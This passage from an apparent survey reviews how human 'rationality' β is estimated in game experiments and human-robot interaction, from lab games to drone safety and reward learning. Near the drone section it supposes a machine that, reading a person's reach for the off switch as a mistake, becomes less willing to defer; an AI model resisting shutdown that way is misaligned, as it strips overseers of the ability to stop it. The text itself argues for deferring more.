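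For example, someone in Left/Right who looks only at the best case compares 2 for Right with 1 for Left. They respond to a gap of 1 instead of 0.5, so if they go Right 73% of the time, their β is 1. Someone who looks only at the worst case sees 0 for both actions and has no reason to prefer either. Neither player considers what the partner is likely to do, so the β from a fit to expected payoffs is a poor measure of how carefully they chose.

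### Noise that varies from game to game

Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated β very precisely from the pooled data, but their estimates from the separate data sets were less precise and varied. The narrow range for the pooled value therefore reflects the amount of data and doesn't mean that the people in all ten experiments shared one β. They suggest 0.20 as a starting point and recommend refitting β for each application because populations differ.

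The experiments also differed in how they paid people. Some paid a fixed number of cents for each point. In others, each point gave a player a 1% chance of a prize, or the experimenter paid for only one game picked at random. Converting all of these payments to expected cents assumes that people treat a small chance of a large prize like a small certain sum. If they do not, some of the variation in β comes from the payment scheme.

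Estimates of β may also depend on the game. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected over 90,000 choices in more than 2,400 computer-generated matrix games. They trained a neural network on these choices, and it predicted behaviour better than the leading theories. To find out what the network had learned, they built a simpler model in which both the noise in people's responses and their reasoning about others depend on the game's complexity. If this model is right, an estimate of β from an easy game will be too high for a hard one, even with the same person and stakes.

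### The same people in four similar games

Melo and colleagues had the same people play several games, which removes differences between populations. They recruited 96 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, for four variants of a card game in which each player names 1, 2 or J (for Joker). The column player's payoffs are the same in every variant, but the row player's change. For instance, if both players name J, the row player gets 30 points in Game 1 and 55 in Game 2. Participants changed partners at random after every round, played in both roles, and earned 90 cents for every 100 points.

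The published choice rates are enough to estimate β in each game, and the table gives the estimates under a uniform prior policy. The action values in the second and fourth columns come from how often the other side actually chose each card. Those in the third column come from assuming that row players expected column players to choose at random.

| Game | Row players | Row players, expecting random play | Column players |
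|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | undefined | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

These values are per point. If the three sessions were about equal in size, the standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.09, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger differences. The true errors are probably somewhat bigger, because each person contributed many choices. A single β clearly doesn't describe the row players across the four games, even though the games have the same three actions and similar stakes.

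The estimate for Game 4 is negative because row players too rarely chose card 2, their best choice. It was worth 19.7 points on average, compared with 17.8 for card 1 and 17.3 for the Joker, but they chose it only 22% of the time and chose card 1 47% of the time. Game 4 is the same as Game 1 except that one of the row player's payoffs for card 1 is 20 instead of 10. This would make card 1 the best choice against a random opponent, but the column players had adjusted to how often row players chose it.

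If we assume row players ignored this adjustment, every estimate that exists is positive. The estimates still differ by a factor of three, and the lowest is in Game 2, which has the highest payoff. Ignoring the opponent doesn't explain the column players' choices. Against a random row player, all three cards are worth the same to them, yet they avoided the Joker in Game 2 and card 2 in Game 4, the cards that earned least in those games. Because everyone played both roles, the same people seem to have responded to their opponents in one role and mostly to their own payoffs in the other.

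Melo and colleagues did not fit β. They applied the test described earlier, in which choice probabilities must move with action values from game to game. With four games, there are 20 inequalities for each role. Their test statistic adds up the squared violations, each scaled by its standard error:

| Data | Test statistic | Value needed to reject at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both roles | 68.2 | 30.0 |
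| Row players | 68.2 | 26.3 |
| Column players | 0 | 6.8 |

They rejected quantal response for the pooled data because of the row players. The column players satisfied every inequality, although their logit estimates ranged from −0.07 to 0.23, so passing the test is no reason to expect a logit β estimated from one game to predict play in another.

Pooling different people's choices might cause a rejection even if each person follows the model, so Melo and colleagues also tested every participant separately. They rejected quantal response for 29 of 96 people at the 5% level, when about 5 rejections would be expected by chance. The other 67 results, which they emphasise are consistent with the model, are weak support for it, because each person made only 40 choices, spread over two or four games, and violated 42% of the inequalities on average. Most of these violations were too uncertain to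 count against the model.

The individual results also depend on what the analyst assumes about beliefs. In the main test, Melo and colleagues assumed people expected opponents to play as they did when in the opposite role. This produced 20 rejections for choices made as row player. When they used the actual play of each person's opponents instead, the number fell to 7. They had also asked some participants what they expected, and using those answers produced 5 rejections among 59 people. Allowing for risk aversion made little difference.

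A rejection can have other causes, since the test also assumes that players in each game settled on a single equilibrium. Still, the broad pattern agrees with earlier work by McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber on two-by-two games. Melo and colleagues report that this study also found that quantal response fits better when the model allows people to differ. For an AI system, this favours estimating a separate β for each person, but records as short as 40 choices may not be enough to show whether the model suits that person.

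### From sharing money to bargaining over it

Madadi Asl and Sadeghi (2025), in *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games*, tried to apply an estimate from one game to a quite different one. In the Dictator game, one player divides 100 points, worth €1, and the other has to accept. In the Ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, and then both get nothing.

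Madadi Asl and Sadeghi used data from an earlier experiment with 240 students at a Dutch university. The experimenters had put the students into 80 groups of three, and two members of each group played either the Dictator game or the Ultimatum game. Madadi Asl and Sadeghi estimated the players' temperature from the offers in each game. They then used the temperature of the Dictator players to predict the offers in the Ultimatum game, and vice versa. They report that both sets of predictions agreed well with the actual offers.

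This study is one of the few attempts to predict behaviour in one kind of game from β in another, but different people played the two games, so the result is about groups of students from the same university, not a trait that a person carries from game to game. The study's model also differs from the choice rule because it weights pairs of strategies by how far the players' expected payoffs are from those in the Nash equilibrium, so its temperature need not equal 1/β.

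In the Dictator game, generosity looks like error if the points kept are the only payoff, because the best action is then to give nothing. A person who always gives away half of 100 points keeps 50, the same as someone who picks amounts at random keeps on average, so their estimated β is 0. In the Ultimatum game, the same offer can be the best one. If the chance of acceptance rises evenly from zero for an offer of 0 to certainty for an offer of 50, offering 50 earns the most on average, and a person who always does so has an infinite estimated β.

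Someone who always offers half is perfectly predictable in both games, yet a β estimated from either game would be useless for predicting their offers in the other. Similar offers in the two games could therefore come from a shared sense of fairness and have little to do with how accurately people judge payoffs. The students also later played a Trust game with gossip. If they knew it was coming, some may have been generous to protect their reputation, and the payoffs of the first game would then leave out part of what they were playing for.

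### Playing against a talking robot

Roth and colleagues ran their gate-choosing experiment to test whether β changes with how an opponent talks. During play, the robot told half of the 40 participants things like "you are a great player" and told the other half that they were terrible. The comments did not depend on how well anyone played, and the robot used the same strategy in both conditions.

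The fitted β was 0.58 for players the robot encouraged and 0.51 for players it discouraged. An extra point of expected value therefore multiplied the odds of choosing a gate by 1.79 in the first group and 1.66 in the second. Roth and colleagues conclude that discouraging comments made people less rational.

The evidence for this is thin. The study fitted one β to the pooled choices of everyone in each condition, without testing whether the two values differ by more than chance. With 20 people per condition, differences between individuals could easily produce the observed difference of 0.08. If the standard deviation of β between people were 0.3, two random groups of 20 would typically differ by about 0.09. In the encouraged group, 15 people beat the robot's score, compared with 16 in the discouraged group.

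Some participants came back for a second session in which the robot switched to the opposite manner, and their results are inconsistent:

| Participants who played two sessions | Encouraging robot | Discouraging robot |
|---|---|---|
| First session | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Second session | 0.49 | 0.30 |

In their first session, these people had a higher β with the discouraging robot. An earlier pilot, *The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* (Roth, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), did fit β to each person separately, but with only two players and eight rounds. There too, the player whom the robot discouraged had the higher estimated rationality.

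Differences between groups of people were larger than the supposed effect of the robot's comments. In the first session, the combined β was 0.33 for the participants who later returned and 0.54 for all 40 participants. Roth and colleagues also cite a value of 0.77 for people who had played the game online against a computer. The online players earned more if they did better, whereas the participants in the robot study received a fixed payment and so may have cared less about the points. An AI system using the online players' β would have overestimated how reliably the people in the laboratory chose good gates.

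The participants who returned had a β of 0.33 in the first session and 0.41 in the second. In both conditions, the estimate also rose over the 35 rounds of the first session. Players weren't told until after the last round whether they had met a guard, so the rise within a session can't have come from seeing results. They may have become quicker at weighing the numbers on the screen, or got used to the robot's chatter, which 30% of participants thought was meant to distract them.

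Roth and colleagues also fitted a version of the choice rule with separate weights for a gate's reward, its penalty and the probability of a guard. The fitted weights show that people were about twice as wary of guards as the payoffs justified, a consistent error that a fit with a single β treats as noise. For a gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of 4 and a one-in-four chance of a guard, raising that chance by ten percentage points lowers the expected value by 1.2 points, the same as cutting the reward by 1.6 points. According to the fitted weights, people reacted as if the reward had fallen by 3.2 points.

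## Recorded human play and people working with machines

In most laboratory games, people make a single choice at a time. In a long game, a person makes hundreds of moves and can repeat the same mistake, and a machine working with them has to act while the record of their moves is still short. Researchers can't observe a person's true β directly, so most studies of such play test either how well a model predicts people's moves or how well a machine performs when it relies on the model. Success on one test doesn't guarantee success on the other, because a machine may be unable to use a good prediction.

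### Mistakes that people repeat

Under the ordinary choice rule, a person's earlier moves have no effect on the prediction once the analyst knows the state and β. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate the problem with a commuter who has three routes to work and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. On the fifth day, the choice rule still predicts route B with high probability.

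Their alternative gives a probability to each whole policy π, meaning a full set of action probabilities for every state:

P(π) ∝ μ(π) exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected total discounted payoff from following π. μ(π) is the policy's weight when β is 0, so it serves as a prior over policies, just as the prior policy does over actions. In this model, a person draws a policy once and keeps it. The analyst updates the policies' probabilities by Bayes' rule after each move, so policies that take route A soon hold most of the probability.

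Laidlaw and Dragan define μ by drawing the action probabilities in each state from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, with a single parameter α. When α is 1, every mixture of actions is equally likely. When α is close to 0, most people nearly always repeat the same action in a given state. They set α to 0.2.

Left/Right against the coin-tossing partner has only one state, so a policy is a probability of going Right. The table compares the two models for β = 2 and α = 0.2, where J is the payoff per round.

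| Record so far | Choice rule's prediction of Right | Policy distribution's prediction of Right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 67% |
| One Left | 73% | 21% |
| Four Lefts | 73% | 5% |

β means something different in the second model. If α is almost 0, everyone always makes the same choice, and β = 2 means that 73% of people always go Right and 27% always go Left. One person's 100 rounds are then a single draw from that population, and tell the analyst no more about β than one round would. Estimating β would take records from many people. The two versions of β also differ in scale when J covers a whole game, as it does in the paper. A habit of going Left costs 0.5 in one round but 50 over 100 rounds, so the same β makes the habit far less likely in a longer game.

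Overcooked, the cooking game used to test Albatross, has too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a neural network that takes the state and 1,000 random numbers and returns action probabilities, so each set of numbers defines one policy. The training favours policies with high payoffs but keeps them varied, using a second network that learns to tell them apart from policies drawn from μ. They then simulate play by 50,000 of these policies and train a sequence model to predict the next action from the earlier ones. This requires the game's rules and payoffs but no human data.

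The predictions were tested on recordings of pairs of people playing in three Overcooked kitchens for about three minutes at a time. In all three kitchens, neither the ordinary choice rule nor a policy trained for the best possible play predicted people's actions better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as an imitation model trained on recordings of other games in the same kitchens. In several places, a person returned to the same state and made the same poor move, and the policy distribution learned to predict it while the choice rule kept predicting a better one.

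This is good evidence that people's errors repeat, but it doesn't test a fitted β. Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10 for both models because lower values made the simulated players earn almost nothing. They scored the predictions by cross-entropy, which is minus the average log-likelihood per action. With a uniform prior policy, β = 0 is random guessing, so a β fitted to the same data by maximum likelihood would have scored at least as well as chance, though perhaps only by being close to zero and predicting very little.

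Pauses may also explain some of the difference. People often stood still in the recordings used to build one of Albatross's test partners. If they did so here too, a choice rule with a uniform prior policy would have given standing still no more prior weight than any other action, while a model that learns from the person's previous moves would quickly have started to predict it. A prior policy that gave standing still more weight might then have improved the choice rule's predictions too.

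A smaller test used simulated people who walked around an obstacle to pick apples. Some always passed it on the same side, and others chose a side at random each time. The policy distribution helped most with the consistent people, but it also did better than the choice rule on the random ones. None of the simulated people turned back halfway, but the choice rule still gave that some probability.

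Laidlaw and Dragan also measured joint performance, replacing the human partner with a network that imitates human play. Machines trained to work with a partner who follows the choice rule tended to do poorly. Machines trained with partners drawn from the policy distribution did better in all three kitchens. Surprisingly, letting the machine remember its partner's earlier moves made little difference, so the gain seems to come from training with a variety of consistent partners rather than from adapting to the current one. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that machines with memory may have been harder to train.

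### Imitation as the prior policy

When recordings of human play are plentiful, an analyst can keep the choice rule and use a policy that imitates human play as the prior policy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach in games that include chess, Go and Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Its programs search ahead for good moves, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy, scaled by a single coefficient. The choice rule follows from this same trade-off between payoff and habit, with 1/β as the coefficient.

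Suppose a chess position has three reasonable moves. The imitation policy gives the probability of each, and a search scores them at 0, 0.5 and 1 pawns.

| Move | Value | β = 0 (imitation) | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 35% | 2% |
| B | 0.5 | 40% | 46% | 24% |
| C | 1 | 10% | 19% | 73% |

At β = 1, the predicted play still looks human, with somewhat fewer mistakes. At β = 5, the model predicts a move that people play only one time in ten. A designer who wants a strong program that people can follow needs a value of β between imitation and pure search.

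The same setup can test whether β improves predictions. The analyst fits β to some games and predicts the moves in others. If a positive β predicts them better than β = 0, the values found by the search contain information about human moves that the imitation policy missed. However, the best β could be positive only because the imitation model is weak. An imitation model trained on more games, or only on games by players of similar skill, would leave less for β to explain. A β chosen to make a program play well isn't an estimate of any person's β, even if the program plays like a person.

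### How much thinking a player does

Good chess players see further ahead than weak ones and make fewer random errors. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object that standard models start from the optimal decision and add the same amount of noise everywhere. Their own model represents a person as an algorithm that improves its answer step by step. They estimate how many steps the person takes before choosing, and call this number the inference budget.

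A lookahead budget can explain play that noise can't, as in the earlier example where a tempting move gains 2 points at once and later costs 1 or 3. If each cost applies in half of the positions, a player who looks only at the immediate gain and has β = 1 still takes the tempting move 88% of the time in every position. The move is right in half of the positions and wrong in the other half, so the ordinary fit gives β = 0 and predicts that the player takes it 50% of the time. A model with a budget of one move correctly predicts 88% in both kinds of position.

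Jacob and colleagues tested budget models on three tasks: inferring people's destinations from their routes, inferring what speakers meant from what they said, and predicting the next move in human chess games. The budget models matched or outperformed Boltzmann models. Since they sometimes only matched them, Boltzmann noise seems to describe some tasks adequately.

The estimated budgets also correlated with measures of the player's skill, the partner's skill and the difficulty of the task. These correlations test the parameter as well as the predictions, because they compare the budget with independent measurements. But a budget that varies with the partner and the task isn't a fixed property of a person. A machine that estimated someone's budget in easy positions might have to estimate it again in harder ones, or when the partner changes.

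In games with other people, thinking further can also mean reasoning about what the others will do. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) applies quantal level-k, the model that did well in the laboratory games, to recordings of real traffic. The method starts with every level of reasoning equally likely for each driver and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each action. It estimates the drivers' rewards at the same time.

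The same update works in Left/Right. Suppose level 0 tosses a coin, and higher levels have β = 2. Level 1 goes Right 73% of the time, and level 2, who expects a level-1 partner, does so 92% of the time. After five Rights in a row, the probabilities of levels 0, 1 and 2 are 4%, 24% and 73%. However, a level-1 player with β = 4.8 would also go Right 92% of the time, so the level is easy to infer here only because the analyst assumed β.

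Tian and colleagues compared their method with two others, including one that labels one driver the leader and the other the follower in advance. They report that inferring the levels explained the drivers' behaviour better. This is evidence about how to model recorded driving, but not about the value of β. They restrict β to between 0 and 1, and because the rewards are also unknown, the data couldn't separate β from the scale of the rewards.

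### β as confidence in the model

A robot that shares a room with people can't wait to collect a long record of their behavior, and it may not know what they are trying to do. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) treat β, the person's apparent rationality, as a measure of how well the robot's model currently describes that person. If the person's movements look irrational under the model, the model may be leaving something out. The robot updates its estimate of β by Bayesian inference as the person moves, and its predictions become more uncertain when the model predicts badly.

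Suppose a drone expects someone to walk straight to a door, and that a straight step is worth 1 more to them than a sideways one. The drone considers two values of β, 5 and 0.2, and starts with a 90% probability on 5, so it predicts a straight step with 95% probability. If the person steps sideways, perhaps to avoid a puddle that the drone can't detect, the probability of β = 5 falls to 12%, and the probability that the next step is straight falls to 60%. The drone now has to allow for the person going either way, so it should leave more room.

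Confidence takes longer to return, as the person has to take about seven straight steps before the drone again assigns about 90% probability to β = 5. One sideways step outweighs many straight ones because it is very unlikely at β = 5, while a straight step is fairly likely at either value. This slow recovery is sensible for a drone that could injure someone, though it could make a robot overly cautious in a crowded room.

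Fisac and colleagues combine these predictions with a method for planning safe flight that bounds how far the physical robot can stray from its planned path. The combination gives a probability that the flight is safe, and they demonstrated it with a quadcopter flying around a person. This probability depends on the human predictions as well as the flight controls, so it matters that the robot detects when its predictions fail. The demonstration concerned prediction and safe movement, and didn't require the drone's β to be a correct estimate of how rational the person was.

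The walker with the puddle may be perfectly rational. This doesn't matter to a drone that only has to keep clear, but it matters a great deal when a machine uses β to decide whether to defer to someone. Suppose a person reaches for the off switch because of a danger the machine hasn't detected. Under the machine's model the action is a mistake, so the estimate of β falls. The machine can't determine from β alone whether the person's judgement is poor or its own model is wrong. If it assumes poor judgement, it becomes less willing to defer just when the person has information it lacks. Treating the low β as a reason to doubt its model would give it a reason to defer more.

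### Calibrating β for each kind of feedback

People can also show a machine what they want by demonstrating a task, choosing between two examples or stopping the machine. Someone may be careful at one of these and clumsy at another. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied whether a robot learns a person's goals better if it uses a separate β for each type of feedback.

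The choice rule applies to all three kinds of feedback. A demonstration is a series of choices among actions, a comparison is a choice between two paths, and a stop is a choice of when to end the robot's path. To estimate β, the researchers first give the person a known set of rewards to pursue and record the feedback. The game is therefore known in this calibration stage, and they fit β to the recorded feedback by maximum likelihood. The robot then uses this estimate to infer rewards it doesn't know.

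The first simulations used small grid worlds in which the colour of a cell determined its reward. The robot fitted β using four reward functions and five pieces of feedback for each. It then received five more pieces of feedback and inferred a new reward function from them. Ghosal and colleagues measured how much reward the robot would lose by acting on its inference. When the simulated person made many mistakes, a robot with a fitted β lost much less than one that assumed β = 1, and about as little as one given the true β.

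Overestimating β caused more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a robot watches a human play five rounds of Left/Right with the coin-tossing partner, and starts out considering the original and swapped rewards equally likely. The rewards are the original ones, and the human's β is 0.5, so there is a 38% chance that the human goes Left at least three times. If the human goes Left exactly three times, a robot that assumes β = 0.5 puts a probability of 56% on the swapped rewards, while one that assumes β = 10 puts 99% on them. Both favor the wrong rewards, but the first is uncertain enough to have a reason to ask again. By contrast, if a human with β = 10 goes Right five times, a robot that assumes β = 0.5 still puts 78% on the correct rewards.

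Ghosal and colleagues show mathematically why overestimating β is dangerous. If a person picks an option worth d less than the best one, the probability of that pick under the true rewards is at most exp(−βd). A single mistake is therefore stronger evidence against the true rewards when the assumed β is higher. Ghosal and colleagues also claim that the true rewards maximise the likelihood at any β when the person makes no mistakes, but their proof is faulty because it compares options under one reward function instead of comparing the likelihood across reward functions. In Left/Right, doubling both rewards makes a choice of Right more probable at every positive β, so the true rewards don't maximise the likelihood.

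#### Biased people

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β rather than assuming β = 1 helped when people cared too little about the future or attended mainly to the most intense moments. It didn't help when they were too optimistic. A robot that knew the exact bias often did much better than one with a fitted β.

The biases differed in how well β carried over to new rewards. The fitted β was much the same for every reward function with short-sighted people, but varied more with optimistic people. Left/Right shows how this can happen. The simulated optimists multiply each outcome's probability by exp(τ × its value) and then rescale. With τ = 1, a human facing the coin-tosser acts as if Right succeeds 88% of the time and Left 73%, and so perceives a value gap of 1.03 instead of 0.5. If the human's own β is 1, the estimate is 2.1. If Left instead always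 pays 0.9, the real gap is 0.1 but the human perceives a gap of 0.86, and the estimate rises to 8.6.

A steady β doesn't guarantee that the robot will infer the right rewards either. When the simulated people cared almost nothing about the future, β hardly varied and the choice rule could match their behaviour closely, but the robot still inferred the wrong rewards. Many different reward functions fitted the behaviour about equally well.

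#### Choosing what to ask

A robot that can choose its questions also needs β to decide which kind of feedback to request. If people are very accurate, the robot learns more from a demonstration than from a comparison, because a demonstration is a choice among many possible paths. It learns more from a comparison if people are very error-prone, because a nearly random demonstration reveals little, while the robot can choose two paths that would make the person's answer informative.

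In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed 1 for all three gave too much weight to the demonstrations and too little to the comparisons. Having the correct β was especially important for choosing the question. In another simulation, demonstrations were the most reliable kind of feedback, but a β of 1 was too high for all three kinds, and the correct β mattered mostly for interpreting the answer. The advice to underestimate β when in doubt is therefore safer for a robot that only interprets feedback than for one that also chooses where to get it.

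#### The user study

Seven people took part in a study with the same kind of grid world. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the demonstration controls slippery so that people would find it harder to show what they meant. They fitted β to the data from four of the reward functions and tested the robot's inferences on the fifth, then repeated this with each of the others held out.

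A fitted β gave better results than β = 1 for demonstrations and about the same for comparisons, where people made few mistakes. The improvement was largest when the robot could choose between the two. This is direct evidence that a person's β, estimated in one known game, can be useful in another with the same rules but different payoffs. The study tested reward inference, though, and the participants didn't carry out a joint task with the robot.

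Seven people are too few to show how often the method would fail. The calibration also used little data. Four reward functions yield twenty comparisons, and if these were like rounds of Left/Right with β = 2, the standard error would be about 1. Anyone who answered all twenty correctly would have an infinite estimate. Each demonstration contains many moves, so demonstrations should give a more precise estimate. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a researcher can't always make someone adopt a set of rewards for calibration. They also caution against treating all human behaviour as noisy but rational, especially where safety is at stake.

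### Estimating a reasoning level during shared control

When a person and a robot move the same object, the robot may have only a fraction of a second to infer what the person is doing. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) estimates the person's level of reasoning for this purpose, using a level-k model with five human levels. At the lowest level, the person ignores the robot, and each higher level is a best reply to the robot's reply to the level below. The computer works out all of these policies in advance.

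During the task, the robot compares the movement it observes with the movement each human level would have produced. It adds up the mismatch Rⱼ for each level j and gives the level a probability proportional to exp(−βRⱼ). Here β sets how quickly the probability falls as the mismatch grows. The researchers set it by hand, to 1.2 in one task and 1 in the other, so it doesn't measure how well the person chooses, even though the formula resembles the choice rule.

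The experiments used simulated humans instead of people. For each short interval, a simulated human picked a level at random from a fixed distribution, which the robot had to estimate. In the first task, which was to bring an abstract system to rest, the KL divergence between the true and estimated distributions fell from between 0.43 and 0.47 to at most 0.042 after eight seconds. The estimates were worse in the second task, which was to move a robot arm with two joints. One simulated human used level 3 in 83% of intervals, but the robot's estimate after a minute was only 36%.

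These tests favoured the method because the simulated human used only policies already in the robot's list, and the researchers built the true distributions with an exponential formula much like the robot's own. They acknowledge that the method can't identify behaviour outside the list. If a real person misread the goal, the robot would still assign them probabilities for the five levels.

The researchers then tested joint performance. Their robot chooses its action by minimising the expected cost over all the levels. They compared it with a robot that replies only to the most likely level and with one that averages its stored replies. In the first task, the results were:

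| Robot's method | Total cost | Robot's effort | Human's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected cost over all levels | 112 | 26 | 68 |
| Reply to the most likely level | 188 | 182 | 65 |
| Average the stored replies | 155 | 122 | 62 |

The new method had the lowest cost, mostly because the robot did much less work. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues report that the simulated human did slightly more. A tired operator might not welcome that. With the robot arm, the cost was 11 for the new method and more than 200,000 for each alternative, so the alternatives were probably too unstable to be a useful comparison.

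All three robots used the estimated levels, so the comparison shows the value of a better response but doesn't isolate the value of the estimate. A comparison with a robot that always assumed the same human level would have been more informative. The formula for the robot's action uses only the average of what the different human levels would do. If the robot considers a push to the left and an equally hard push to the right equally likely, it acts as if the person won't push at all. It doesn't become more cautious when it is unsure, unlike the drone in the earlier example, which leaves more room.
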